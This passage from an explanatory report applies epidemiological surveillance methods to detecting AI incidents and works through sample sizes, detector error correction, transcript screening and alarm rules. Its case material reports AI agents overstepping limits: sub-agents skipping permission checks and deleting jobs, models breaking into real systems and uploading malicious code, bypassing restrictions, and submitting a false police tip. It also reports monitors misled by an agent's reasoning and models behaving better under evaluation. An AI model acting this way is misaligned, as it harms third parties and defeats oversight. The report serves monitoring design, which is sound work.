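Some faults exist only in certain deployments, perhaps because those deployers gave an agent the same badly written instructions. If a fault affects 2 percent of deployments, the team can use the first formula again, counting sites instead of conversations:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.98) = 149 sites

With only 30 sites, the chance of including an affected one is 45 percent, and reading a million transcripts at each wouldn't raise it.

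A team can also miss the fault by reading too few transcripts per site. In the illustration below, 2 percent of deployments have the fault, it appears in 1 of every 100 transcripts from those deployments, and reviewers always recognise it. The team wants a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once.

| Transcripts read per site | Sites needed | Total transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 574 | 17,220 |
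| 100 | 235 | 23,500 |
| 1,000 | 149 | 149,000 |
| 10,000 | 149 | 1,490,000 |

Raising the sample from 1,000 transcripts per site to 10,000 adds more than a million transcripts but doesn't reduce the number of sites needed. Cutting it to 100 eliminates most of the reading but requires 86 more sites, so the best sample size per site depends on whether recruiting sites or reviewing transcripts costs more.

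The figure of 149 assumes that the sites are a random sample from a very large number of deployments. A smaller population needs fewer sites. If there were only 200 deployments, four of them faulty, 105 sites would be enough.

### How many incidents happen before the first catch

For early warning, the team needs to know how much harm may occur before it notices a problem. Suppose it monitors a share f of all use, and its detector catches a share s of the incidents there. Each new incident then has a chance of f × s of being the first one caught. The average number of incidents up to and including that one is:

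1 / (f × s)

With 2 percent of use monitored and a sensitivity of 70 percent, the team would catch 1.4 percent of incidents, so it would take an average of 1 / 0.014, or about 71, incidents to catch the first. Chance makes this number vary widely. Half the time, the team would catch at least one of the first 50, but about one time in 20 it would take more than 213.

The calculation relies on several assumptions:

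- Incidents are independent, and each is equally likely to occur in any given part of the population's use.
- The detector has the same chance of catching each one.
- Reviewers check the records immediately.
- The detector's false alarms don't delay the response to a real case.

The first is the most likely to fail. If an update makes a model dangerous everywhere at once, the estimate of 71 is reasonable. If the fault is in a single deployment, and deployments are equal in size, there is a 98 percent chance that it is outside the monitored 2 percent. In that case the team would never catch the fault, even after thousands of incidents.

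In veterinary research, *Quantification of the sensitivity of early detection surveillance* (Cameron, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) similarly multiplies the share of the population under surveillance by the share checked in time and by the sensitivity of the test. If the goal is to detect a disease within a week but testing takes place every four weeks, the share checked in time is 25 percent. An AI team that searched transcripts from one week in four and deleted the rest would likewise need about 286 incidents, on average, to catch its first. If it kept all the transcripts and searched them once a month, it would miss no more incidents than if it searched every week, but harm could continue for weeks before a search found it.

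Cameron and colleagues also compare ways of catching the first outbreak of a disease, using invented but plausible figures. Ten sentinel herds chosen at random among 1,020 farms had about a 0.9 percent chance of detecting it in time. Placing five of the herds in a small border area where the disease was far more likely to arrive raised the chance to 22 percent. In an example about a different disease, reports from farmers had a 61 percent chance of detection because nearly every herd had someone watching it. A sentinel system is therefore a poor way to catch a single first case unless the team has a good idea where it will occur.

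A problem that spreads needs a different calculation. Mastin, van den Bosch and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying the hidden costs of imperfect detection for early detection surveillance*, estimate how common an infection will have become by the time someone finds it. For an AI team, there is a 95 percent chance that the share of use affected at first detection will be below:

3 × r × e^(rλ) / (s × transcripts searched per day)

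A backlog in reviewing transcripts has the same effect as a longer delay before new cases become detectable. Suppose people share a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards, and its use grows by about 10 percent a day, doubling every week. A team that searches 1,000 transcripts a day with 70 percent sensitivity would probably notice the prompt before it appeared in 1 of every 2,300 transcripts. With a one-week backlog, the team would probably notice it before it appeared in 1 of every 1,200.

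The amount of sampling also depends heavily on how early the team needs to know. In Wohl and colleagues' example, a new variant starts as one infection among 10,000 and grows at the same 10 percent a day. Finding it within 30 days, with 95 percent confidence, takes 158 sequences a day, compared with 28 a day to find it by day 47, just before it reaches 1 percent of infections.

Average detection times can hide how unpredictable detection is. Oliveira Roster, Kissler and colleagues (2024), in *Surveillance strategies for the detection of new pathogen variants across epidemiological contexts*, simulated a new coronavirus variant in New York City. In one scenario, the same surveillance plan took from 16 to 145 days to find it. Concentrating tests in one borough sped up detection of variants that began there but delayed detection of those that began elsewhere. When the researchers fixed the number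 of sequences, collecting more tests made little difference. Similarly, an AI team shouldn't expect earlier warnings from storing more transcripts unless it also searches more of them.

### Correcting a rate for detector errors

A detector misses some cases and flags some harmless transcripts, so the share it flags is not the incident rate. The Rogan-Gladen formula, published in 1978, corrects for both errors. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive it by adding up the two sources of flags:

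flagged share = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies this formula from medicine to language models that grade other models' answers. It estimates the graders' sensitivity and specificity from answers whose correct grades are known.

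Suppose a million conversations contain 100 cases of a rare incident. A detector with 70 percent sensitivity and 99.9 percent specificity catches 70 of the cases and wrongly flags about 1,000 harmless conversations. The formula converts those 1,070 flags into the correct rate of 100 per million, but only if the team knows the specificity almost perfectly. In the next illustration, the team applies the formula believing that the specificity is 99.90 percent.

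| Actual specificity | Conversations flagged | Corrected rate per million | True rate per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.89% | 1,170 | 243 | 100 |
| 99.90% | 1,070 | 100 | 100 |
| 99.91% | 970 | −43 | 100 |

An error of 0.01 percentage points in specificity more than doubles the estimate or makes it negative. To measure specificity that precisely, the team would have to check about 384,000 harmless conversations by hand. For rare incidents, having people read every flagged transcript is usually better. If they correctly reject all the false alarms, 70 confirmed cases remain, and dividing by the sensitivity of 0.7 gives an estimate of 100 incidents.

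The same weakness appears in medicine, even when the condition being measured is much more common. Edwards and colleagues give the example of an East African study in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3 percent, had a positive rapid test for HIV. The correction lowers the estimate to 2.4 percent, but with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the true rate could be near zero. Most of the uncertainty comes from the test's specificity, which an earlier study had measured in only 32 people without HIV.

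Analysts often replace negative estimates with zero, which can bias the results. In the simulations in *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (2021), this replacement made the corrected estimates too high on average when at most 5 percent of people were truly positive and the test's specificity was 95 percent or lower. A team that averages results over many sites should therefore keep the negative values until it has calculated the average.

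The formula also becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1, because it then divides by a number close to zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) reports that the margin of error can then grow sharply, and that a team can reuse measured error rates for a different model only if the detector performs equally well on both. After an update changes how a model writes or reasons, a sentinel team should recheck its detector before applying the old correction.

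### What a clean result establishes

Veterinary authorities often need to show that a country is free of a disease without testing every animal. *Evaluation of the application of the Czech Republic*, on the sheep disease scrapie, acknowledges that absolute proof isn't possible. Authorities instead choose a threshold called the design prevalence and test enough animals or herds to be confident of finding at least one infection if the disease is that common. *Scientific report on the analysis of the 2‐year compulsory intensified monitoring*, also on scrapie, explains that after a clean result with a design prevalence of 10 percent, up to 10 percent of the population could still be infected.

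*Lumpy skin disease epidemiological report IV* gives a typical plan for a cattle disease. The threshold is 3.5 percent of herds, the test has a sensitivity of 80 percent, and the confidence level is 95 percent. The plan requires 106 herds, the same number that the first formula in this section gives:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.035 × 0.8) = 106

An AI team could use the same approach to state, for example, that it is 95 percent confident that fewer than 2 percent of deployments have a certain fault. It should choose the threshold before seeing the results, based on how much harm would be tolerable. A threshold of 1 in 10,000 might be reasonable for wrong dates in meeting notes but far too high for fatal drug doses.

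*Coordinated surveillance system under the One Health approach for cross‐border pathogens* stresses that a single positive test does not show that a disease's prevalence is above the threshold. If a team finds one case in 30,000 independent conversations, the 95 percent confidence interval for the rate runs from about 1 in 1.2 million to 1 in 5,400. The case still deserves investigation, but it is weak evidence of how common the problem is.

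Stevenson describes a version of the method that allows for false alarms. It sets a cut-point, and the population passes if the number of positive tests is no higher than expected from false alarms. This would not work well for rare AI incidents. In 30,000 conversations, a detector with 99.9 percent specificity would raise about 30 false alarms if there were no cases, and about 32 flags in total if the rate were 1 in 10,000. Chance variation is much larger than that difference, so people would have to review the flags.

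Clean results can build up over time, but they also go out of date. Some of the methods Stevenson lists start with an estimate of the chance that a population is free of disease, then allow for the chance that the disease has entered since the last test. If P is the chance before testing and S is the chance that testing would have found the disease at the design prevalence, then after a clean result:

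chance of being free = P / (P + (1 − P)(1 − S))

In an invented example, a team starts with a 50 percent chance that a fault is absent and runs a search that has a 95 percent chance of finding the fault if it is present. If the search finds nothing, the chance that the fault is absent rises to 95 percent. If there is a 10 percent chance that an update introduces the fault during the next quarter, the chance of absence falls to 86 percent, and another clean search raises it to 99 percent. After a complete change of model, the team may have little reason to rely on the earlier searches.

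A clean result is also worthless if the detector can't recognise the problem. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes food and drink orders. Its automatic quality check passed all 100 test conversations in one batch, while human reviewers found 23 distinct defects in them. Applying the rule of three to the check's results would have given an upper limit of 3 percent for the share of conversations with a problem. The Rogan-Gladen formula couldn't have corrected the estimate either, because with no flags it gives zero or a negative number.

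The check failed because it responded only to crashes and a few fixed rules, and ignored the notes in which a language model had described many of the problems. These were test conversations with one company's agent, chosen to be difficult, so the miss rate may not apply elsewhere. But any team could make the same mistake, so teams should test their detectors on known cases before interpreting a sample in which the detector found nothing.

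A clean result also doesn't cover records that nobody searched. When Anthropic looked for safety tests in which its models had broken into real outside systems, it first scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model could have had internet access. That scan found three incidents. The company later discovered a fourth in a set of transcripts with internet access that it had left out. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and the search found no other incidents as severe. Even the larger search covered only Anthropic's own testing and training records, so it can't rule out similar incidents among customers.

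## Finding cases in a site's records

Every estimate so far depends on somebody finding the cases in a site's records. A busy site can produce millions of transcripts, far more than people can read, so a practical search has five steps:

1. The site logs enough for a reviewer to apply the case definition.
2. A cheap screen checks every transcript and flags a small share.
3. A stronger model reads the flagged transcripts in full.
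4. People read what is left and decide which events are cases.
5. People also read a random selection of unflagged transcripts to estimate how many cases the screens missed.

### What to log

A reviewer applying the earlier definition of a forbidden file deletion needs the instructions in force, every command the agent gave and its result, and any approvals. The log should also record the model version, a run identifier and the files that existed before and after. Sidhu and colleagues would add changes to the agent's task or permissions, and organisational records such as which safeguards were supposed to be in place. They warn that agents' memory systems may not preserve enough to trace an incident.

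Agents can also start other agents, so the log has to link each agent to the run that started it. The security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) describes an incident in which an Anthropic employee whose AI use wasn't logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started sub-agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. People found out only because of the deletion. Anthropic believes the agent was trying to delete its own jobs and made a mistake, but has no record that could confirm this.

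A site should also log what its detector is doing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that, from May 2025 to April 2026, one setting turned off both the filters on Anthropic's human-feedback platforms and the logging of anything they would have flagged. An empty list of flags looks the same whether the detector found nothing or never ran. A site can catch this failure by feeding the detector a few known cases every day and alerting someone if it misses them.

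Anthropic could search the transcripts from those months afterwards because it still had them. Claude Sonnet 5 checked the messages people had sent and flagged 1,197 transcripts. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and another 378 came from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62, plus a random sample of 30 from the 378, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

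Sites therefore need to keep transcripts long enough to search them again and link those from the same account. Anthropic has caught several attacks only by looking across many requests over time, according to ai.rud.is, and is moving toward keeping data for 30 days on its most capable models. That is long enough to connect related requests, but too short for an incident discovered seven months later, as one of Anthropic's was.

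### Why one screen is not enough

Suppose 10 million transcripts contain 10 true cases, and the first screen has a sensitivity of 90 percent and a specificity of 99 percent. It catches 9 of the cases but also wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless transcripts, or about 100,000, so only about one flag in 11,000 is a true case. At five minutes each, one person would need more than four years to read the flagged transcripts.

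A second review with the same accuracy makes the work manageable:

| Illustration (invented numbers) | True cases | Harmless transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| In the records | 10 | 9,999,990 |
| Left after the first screen | 9 | about 100,000 |
| Left after the second review | 8.1 on average | about 1,000 |

People now have about 84 hours of reading, but the two stages together catch only 81 percent of the cases (0.9 × 0.9). The team has to use that figure when it corrects its rate for detector error.

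The example also assumes that the two stages' errors are unrelated. In practice, if the first model wrongly flags a harmless transcript, the second may wrongly flag it too. If the second review cleared only 90 percent of the false flags, people would have to read about 10,000 transcripts.

Rates this low are plausible for some behaviors. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the company's automated monitoring found agents getting around restrictions in fewer than 0.01 percent of completions (single model responses) and clearly dishonest behavior in fewer than 0.0002 percent. In 10 million completions, that would be fewer than 1,000 cases of getting around restrictions and fewer than 20 of clear dishonesty. The true numbers could be higher, because these figures include only what the monitoring caught.

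The best quick screen looks for something that every case must contain. To find forbidden file deletions, a text search could exclude every run without a deletion command. This would miss almost no cases, unless an agent deleted files through a script whose contents the log didn't record.

Screening for dangerous topics is less selective. Anthropic ran its cyberattack classifiers on transcripts of three incidents that occurred during hacking exercises. The classifiers flagged all three almost immediately, probably because the instructions described an attack. They would presumably flag a harmless run of the same exercise just as quickly, and Anthropic doesn't use them in its cybersecurity tests because they flag so much.

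### The second review and the human readers

The stronger model should read the whole transcript alongside the case definition and identify which conditions the event meets. The team must decide whether to show it the agent's written reasoning, which can mislead it.

In one of those incidents, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious code to PyPI, a public repository of software packages, while repeatedly writing that the internet it had reached was simulated. Anthropic later ran the transcript through its regular monitor, a prompted Claude Opus 4.8, which flagged only about 1 percent of the actions because the written reasoning led it to treat the activity as allowed. Without that reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50 percent.

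Removing the reasoning can also hide a case. In another incident, the monitor flagged an internal research model only because the model's reasoning described the harm. The monitor flagged nothing when it was given only the instructions, commands and results. A team could run the review both with and without the reasoning and pass on anything that either version flags, though this would produce more false flags.

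Even a good monitor can miss incidents if it checks only a small sample of the traffic. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's August report described one internal monitor that checked every response from common agent setups in which the model had reasoned at length. Another checked 25 percent of the impactful actions by common coding agents, but only 0.2 percent of other internal requests involving tools. The cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating all occurred among the requests sampled at 0.2 percent.

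The Mythos 5 run contained about 1,900 actions. A monitor that sampled 0.2 percent of individual actions would check about four of them. If it had a 1 percent chance of flagging each action it checked, it would have about a 4 percent chance of flagging any part of the run. Anthropic has since extended its monitoring to nearly all internal use of agents.

People make the final decision, and they can also look beyond the log by asking the user what was lost or checking a backup. In Anthropic's system, about 50 agent runs a week reached this stage. Human reviewers also make mistakes. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that some reviewers dismissed correct warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms, which left the tasks in use for longer. Those reviewers were judging training tasks rather than incidents, but incident reviewers could develop the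 same habit after reading many false alarms.

A sentinel team can guard against this by requiring reviewers to record, for every dismissal, which condition in the case definition the event failed to meet. A second person can then read some of the dismissed transcripts without seeing the first decision.

### Measuring what the screens missed

Reading a random sample of unflagged transcripts is the most direct check on the screens, but it is weak when cases are rare. In the example above, the first screen leaves about 9.9 million transcripts unflagged, and one of them is a true case. If people read a random 10,000 and find no cases, the upper limit by the rule of three is 3 in 10,000, or almost 3,000 missed cases. To be 95 percent confident of fewer than 10 missed cases, they would have to read about 2.6 million transcripts.

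The stronger model could extend the check by reading 100,000 unflagged transcripts chosen at random and passing perhaps 1,000 to human reviewers. If the model catches 90 percent of cases and the reviewers found none, the upper limit on missed cases would fall to about 330, still far more than the 9 cases the first screen caught.

Most screens give each transcript a score and flag those above a cut-off, so the team can concentrate on transcripts just below it. Suppose a more common type of incident leaves 100 missed cases, and 80 of them are among the 100,000 highest-scoring unflagged transcripts. Reading a random 5,000 of those 100,000 transcripts would turn up about four cases. Each represents 20, which gives the correct estimate of 80. Reading a random 5,000 from the whole unflagged pile would probably turn up none. The team should still read some low-scoring transcripts, because the cases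 a screen does not detect at all will be among them.

The transcripts that the second review rejected are worth checking separately. In the example, these 99,000 transcripts contain 0.9 true cases on average, so cases are about 90 times as common among them as among the transcripts that the first screen rejected.

Another method is to plant known cases in the records. If the screens catch 90 of 100, their sensitivity for cases of that kind is probably between 82 and 95 percent. But planted cases resemble incidents somebody has already thought of, so the estimate is likely to be too high for new kinds of incident. A team can reduce this problem by asking outsiders to write the cases. In February and March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks trying to defeat Anthropic's monitoring and found several new weaknesses.

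### How Anthropic searched its records in 2026

Anthropic's report on its search for break-ins by its own models is one of the most detailed public accounts of such work. OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face breach on July 21 prompted the search. Until then, Anthropic had monitored some high-risk tests in real time but had generally run only automated checks on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

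Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the review began on July 23 and that the company halted its cybersecurity tests that day after finding transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet. By July 24 it had identified three incidents, involving six of the 141,006 test runs it reviewed. It notified the affected organisations on July 27 and published its findings on July 30.

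All three incidents occurred in exercises where Claude had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Claude was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it on. One incident was the PyPI upload. In another, four runs of Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. In the third, the internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

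To save time, Anthropic had relied on AI agents to search the records. The agents missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff noticed the set in August while gathering material for METR, and a scan of it revealed a fourth incident, from January. In that incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable, tried to abandon the task, and then broke into another organisation's systems.

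Reading more of the unflagged transcripts in July would not have revealed the January incident, because its transcript wasn't among those searched. A team can catch this kind of error by comparing its list of transcripts with an independent count of runs, for example from the system that starts them or from computing bills. It should do this before looking for cases.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and reported in September that it had found nothing else as severe. The search covered all the transcripts of its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, as well as training tasks, sub-agent logs and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. This is a good screen because every case must contain such signs. It flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9 percent of the total.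 If Claude's review of them had a specificity of 99 percent, people would still have had about 92,000 false flags to read, so a search on this scale needs a much more accurate second stage than the one in the example.

Anthropic already knew about all four incidents that its scan of 481 million transcripts found, although the headline of The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* suggests that the scan discovered them. Finding them again was a useful but small test, because a search that catches four out of four known cases could still have a sensitivity as low as 47 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The test was also easy, because Anthropic designed the search after studying these cases.

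In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described milder behavior in four categories:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to avoid the limits of a tool for fetching web pages

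Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact and were significantly less severe than the earlier four. That assessment is consistent with the September result, which ruled out only incidents of similar or greater severity. A team that reports finding nothing should likewise state how serious an event had to be to count.

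These actions also show that a case can look ordinary in a log. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a local police department a tip about a homicide, claiming to recall someone who matched the description. The model left the name and contact fields blank. A screen for hacking would find only a submitted web form, and a reviewer would have to know that the agent should not have submitted it.

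The six runs among 141,006, about 1 in 23,500, can't be used to estimate the rate in ordinary deployments. The records were mainly Anthropic's own, not customers', and the models were running without their usual safeguards, under instructions to break into computers, in exercises built by a single outside partner. Many companies' logs will also be less complete than Anthropic's and harder for outsiders to search.

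### Failures that trigger no alert

Neither of the two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by July 30 had noticed the break-in. Detectors miss many less dramatic failures too. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined Microsoft's records from June 2020 to February 2024. People, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of generative AI incidents, compared with 13.7 percent of incidents in other cloud services. False alarms made up 11.0 percent of the incidents that automated monitors reported for generative AI, compared with 3.8 percent for other services.

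The services were new, which partly explains the gap. Almost half were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools for other kinds of software. The gap may have narrowed since early 2024.

Among the severe incidents that Chen and colleagues studied closely, 49.8 percent involved poor performance and 35.7 percent involved failed deployments. Invalid output, such as poor answers or a broken content filter, is the category closest to harmful AI behavior, and it accounted for only 14.5 percent. Users often had to report invalid output themselves, so monitors may miss a larger share of harmful behavior than the overall figure of 38.3 percent suggests. That figure also leaves out incidents that neither a monitor nor a person noticed.

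In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) examined 36 incidents from court documents, regulatory filings and other public sources. In 53 percent of them, the failure was discovered only through an audit, a complaint or a manual review, usually weeks or months later. This figure is rough because the sample is small and not random, and because it depends largely on one researcher's classifications. It also can't include failures that are still undiscovered.

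Bajaj's distinction between two reasons a failure goes undetected is more useful to a sentinel team. Sometimes the records contain the evidence, but nobody has set up a check for it. Air Canada's chatbot told a grieving passenger that he could claim a discounted fare after travelling, and no part of the system compared its answer with the airline's policy. A site could add that comparison. In other cases, nothing in the records distinguishes a failure from normal operation, and the team needs a new source of evidence, such as follow-up interviews with users.

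Complaints can help with both problems if the site can match each one to a transcript. Suppose a site confirms 20 complaints, and its screens had flagged 12 of those transcripts. The screens' sensitivity for harms that people complain about is then roughly 60 percent. The team can use the other eight transcripts to improve the screens, but it then needs new cases to measure sensitivity again.

Anthropic warns that models may recognise when someone is evaluating them and behave better as a result. If they also do this at sentinel sites, the incident rate measured there will underestimate the rate in unmonitored deployments, however carefully reviewers read the transcripts.

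### What privacy-preserving summaries lose

Some sites let reviewers read few conversations or none. These sites can share summaries instead, like the grouped descriptions and counts in Anthropic's pilot with outside researchers. Summaries expose much less personal information, but they can still expose some. Sidhu and colleagues mention research on attacks that re-identify people even in pseudonymised or aggregated data.

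Summaries work well for the denominator of a rate. A site can use them to report how many agent runs could delete files, which model versions they used and what kind of work they did, without revealing what anyone wrote. Summaries can also show changes in common problems, as long as the model that writes them stays the same.

Summaries of grouped conversations are much less suitable for finding rare cases. If the site removed groups of fewer than 50 conversations, the 9 true cases that the first screen caught in the earlier example would disappear. If the site merged them into a larger group called "problems with files", they would be hidden among harmless complaints. A summary also loses the order of events and the exact wording of instructions, so a reviewer can't tell whether a user prohibited a deletion before or after it happened. The reviewer also can't reclassify old cases when the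 case definition changes, or check whether the model summarized the conversation accurately.

A site can keep more of this information by having the model fill in a short form for each flagged transcript. The form would record whether the event met each condition in the case definition, along with the model version, the severity and a random identifier. Outside reviewers would receive the forms. A few people at the site would read the full transcripts of likely cases and a random sample of the rest, then report how often the forms were wrong, which the outside reviewers could not work out from the forms alone.

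## Watching indirect signals beyond the sites

Sentinel sites' records cover only the deployments that agreed to take part. Harm in other deployments can still show up in data collected for other reasons, such as counts of refund requests or calls to a crisis line. Public health agencies have monitored indirect signals like these for more than two decades, a practice called syndromic surveillance.

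### From a patient's complaint to a daily alarm

When a patient arrives at an emergency department with a fever and a cough, a nurse types a few words about the patient's complaint into the hospital's computer, and the hospital sends them to a health agency. The agency's software looks for key terms and assigns the visit to a symptom group, such as respiratory illness. It then compares each group's count for the day with a recent baseline and raises an alarm if the count is unusually high.

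*Enhancing Time-Series Detection Algorithms for Automated Biosurveillance* (Tokars, Burkom and colleagues, 2009) traces these systems to the late 1990s, when computerized records were becoming available and agencies feared bioterrorism. Some agencies also track sales of over-the-counter remedies. *Estimating the Effectiveness of Early Control Measures through School Absenteeism Surveillance* applied the same approach to absences from rural primary schools in China. Agencies don't have enough staff to interpret all this data, so they need a statistical rule to pick out the days to examine more closely.

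### Three kinds of alarm rule

The US Early Aberration Reporting System (EARS) offers some of the simplest rules. They need only a week or so of history, which suits AI products that change often. Its C2 rule measures how far today's count is above normal:

C2 = (today's count − baseline mean) / baseline standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much the counts usually vary. A C2 above 3 triggers an alarm. Suppose a company received 12, 15, 11, 14, 13, 12 and 14 complaints about its AI assistant on the seven baseline days.

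1. The counts add up to 91, so the mean is 13.
2. The squared differences from the mean add up to 12.
3. Dividing by 6, one fewer than the number of days, gives 2, and the square root is a standard deviation of about 1.41.
4. The threshold is 13 + 3 × 1.41, or about 17.2.

If 19 complaints arrive today, C2 is 4.2 and the rule raises an alarm.

EARS has two related rules, and *Comparison of statistical algorithms for daily syndromic surveillance aberration detection* gives the formulas for all three. C1 uses the seven days before today as its baseline. C2 leaves a two-day gap between the baseline and today, so that the start of a problem doesn't raise the baseline it is compared with. Suppose complaints climb slowly after the baseline week, to 16, 17 and 18. By the third day, C1's baseline includes the 16 and the 17, so its threshold has risen to about 20 and it raises no alarm. C2 still uses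 the original week, so 18 complaints trigger an alarm.

C3 subtracts 1 from each of the last three days' C2 scores, replaces negative results with zero, and adds up the results. It raises an alarm when the total exceeds 2. If we simplify the arithmetic by using the original baseline for every day, C3 reaches 2.9 on the second day of the climb, a day before C2 raises an alarm.

A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, is better at detecting a small rise that lasts. It keeps a running total of how far each count exceeds what is normal:

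new total = max(0, old total + z − k)

Here z is the day's distance from the mean in standard deviations, and k is an allowance for ordinary variation, often 0.5. If complaints settle at 15 a day, z is 1.41 and the total grows by 0.91 a day. With an alarm level of 4, the rule triggers an alarm on the fifth day. C2 would not trigger one, because 15 is below its threshold, and the higher level would soon become its baseline.

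The Farrington method, which the statistician Paddy Farrington and colleagues published in 1996, is designed for weekly counts with a long history:

1. It takes counts from the same time of year, typically a seven-week window in each of the last five years.
2. A regression estimates the count to expect this week, allowing for any long-term trend.
3. Past weeks with unusually high counts get less weight, so that old outbreaks don't hide new ones.
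4. The method calculates an upper limit from the expected count and its usual variation.
5. It divides the excess over the expected count by the gap between that count and the limit. A score above 1 raises an alarm.

If the expected count is 40, the limit is 57 and the actual count is 63, the score is 23/17, or 1.35.

Few AI products have been in stable use for five years. A crisis line may have a long enough record to use the Farrington method on its total calls, but its record of calls that mention chatbots will be much shorter. For most AI signals, a team could start with C2 to detect sudden jumps and add a CUSUM for slow rises. After a major model update, the team should compare the first days of data with the old baseline before restarting both baselines. Otherwise, any problems caused by the update would be counted as normal in the new baselines.

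### Reducing false alarms

Even when nothing is wrong and the counts follow a bell curve, the seven-day rule raises an alarm on about 1.5 percent of days. If the team knew the true mean and standard deviation, a threshold of three standard deviations would raise an alarm on only 0.13 percent of days, but a single week of data gives only a rough estimate of both.

That is tolerable for one stream but not for hundreds. A team might track 500 streams, such as complaints about 50 products in ten countries. With a false-alarm rate of 1 percent per stream per day, it would average five false alarms a day, or 35 a week. If one real problem occurred each week and the rule caught 80 percent of them, only about one alarm in 45 would be real.

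A higher threshold reduces false alarms but also misses smaller problems. To get down to one false alarm a week across 500 well-behaved streams, the seven-day rule would need a threshold of about seven standard deviations. In the complaints example, that raises the threshold from 17 complaints a day to 23. *FluBreaks* ran alarm rules on search data with thresholds from three to nine standard deviations.

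Another option is to require two alarms in a row. If false alarms were independent from day to day, this rule would produce one false alarm every 20 days across the 500 streams. In practice they would be more frequent, because an unusually low baseline week can trigger alarms on several consecutive days. Waiting for a second alarm also delays the response to a real problem.

New York City's health department looked for improvements that didn't depend only on the threshold. *Evaluating and implementing temporal, spatial, and spatio-temporal methods for outbreak detection* used real emergency-visit data from 2007 to 2009 to test four changes to C2 that Tokars and colleagues had suggested. Separating weekdays from weekends and lengthening the baseline made little difference, so the researchers kept only the other two.

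One change was to raise the minimum standard deviation from 0.2 to 1.0. In a quiet stream, a single complaint after a week with none would be five standard deviations above the mean under the old minimum, enough to trigger an alarm. Under the new minimum, it takes three complaints to reach the alarm level.

The other change was to adjust for the total number of visits. Suppose an AI assistant usually has 13,000 conversations and 13 complaints a day, but today it has 19,000 conversations and 19 complaints. Complaints rose only because more people used the assistant, so the adjusted rule raises no alarm.

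The weekday result may not carry over to AI used at work. A support desk that gets 20 complaints each weekday and two on each weekend day has a seven-day threshold of about 41. Saturday complaints could rise tenfold, to 20, without crossing it. For a stream like this, a team should compare Saturdays with earlier Saturdays.

Researchers often don't know when a real outbreak began, so it is harder to measure how quickly the rules detect one. Many evaluations therefore use artificial outbreaks. Tokars and colleagues added extra cases to real data and found that changing the rules in ways like these may improve sensitivity. *A Simulation-Based Study on the Comparison of Statistical and Time Series Forecasting* compared the three EARS rules on synthetic data and found that C3 did best. Results like these depend on the shape of the simulated outbreak, and AI failures may look different. An AI team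 could run a similar test by adding invented complaints to its own past data, some as a sudden jump after an update and others as a slow rise over a month.

### How attention misled Google Flu Trends

Better rules can't fix a signal that measures the wrong thing. Google launched Flu Trends in 2008 to estimate the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness one to two weeks before CDC published its own figures. *Social media* describes how Google tracked 50 million common search queries, compared each with CDC's data, and combined the 45 best matches in one model. Early reports put its accuracy at 97 percent.

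Google Flu Trends then failed twice. According to *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation*, it missed the first US wave of the 2009 H1N1 pandemic, and Google recalibrated it. In the 2012–13 season, it greatly overestimated flu-like illness and put the peak three weeks late. Google recalibrated it again but stopped publishing estimates in 2015.

The usual explanation for the overestimates is that news coverage of flu led people who weren't ill to search for it. The model also couldn't separate flu from other illnesses with similar symptoms. Google probably made the model fragile too by choosing queries from 50 million candidates, because some of them will match past flu seasons by coincidence.

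News had a similar effect when COVID-19 appeared. *United States Influenza Search Patterns Since the Emergence of COVID-19* found six weeks in which flu searches departed from a forecast based on earlier patterns. Searches peaked in one of those weeks, but CDC's reports of flu-like illness showed no matching peak.

Complaints about AI are open to the same distortion. After a widely reported death, more callers may mention chatbots to a crisis line even if chatbots are no more dangerous than before. A team can check for this in several ways:

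- It can record when each event happened as well as when somebody reported it. If many of the new reports describe events from before the news story, people have become more willing to report.
- It can follow a comparison stream that the suspected fault shouldn't affect, such as complaints about the same product's billing. If both rise together, the cause is probably broader than the fault.
- It can look at signals that don't depend on anyone's attention, such as automatic restorations from backup.

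None of these is conclusive, but they are cheap, and a team can set them up before the first alarm.

### Where AI harm might leave traces

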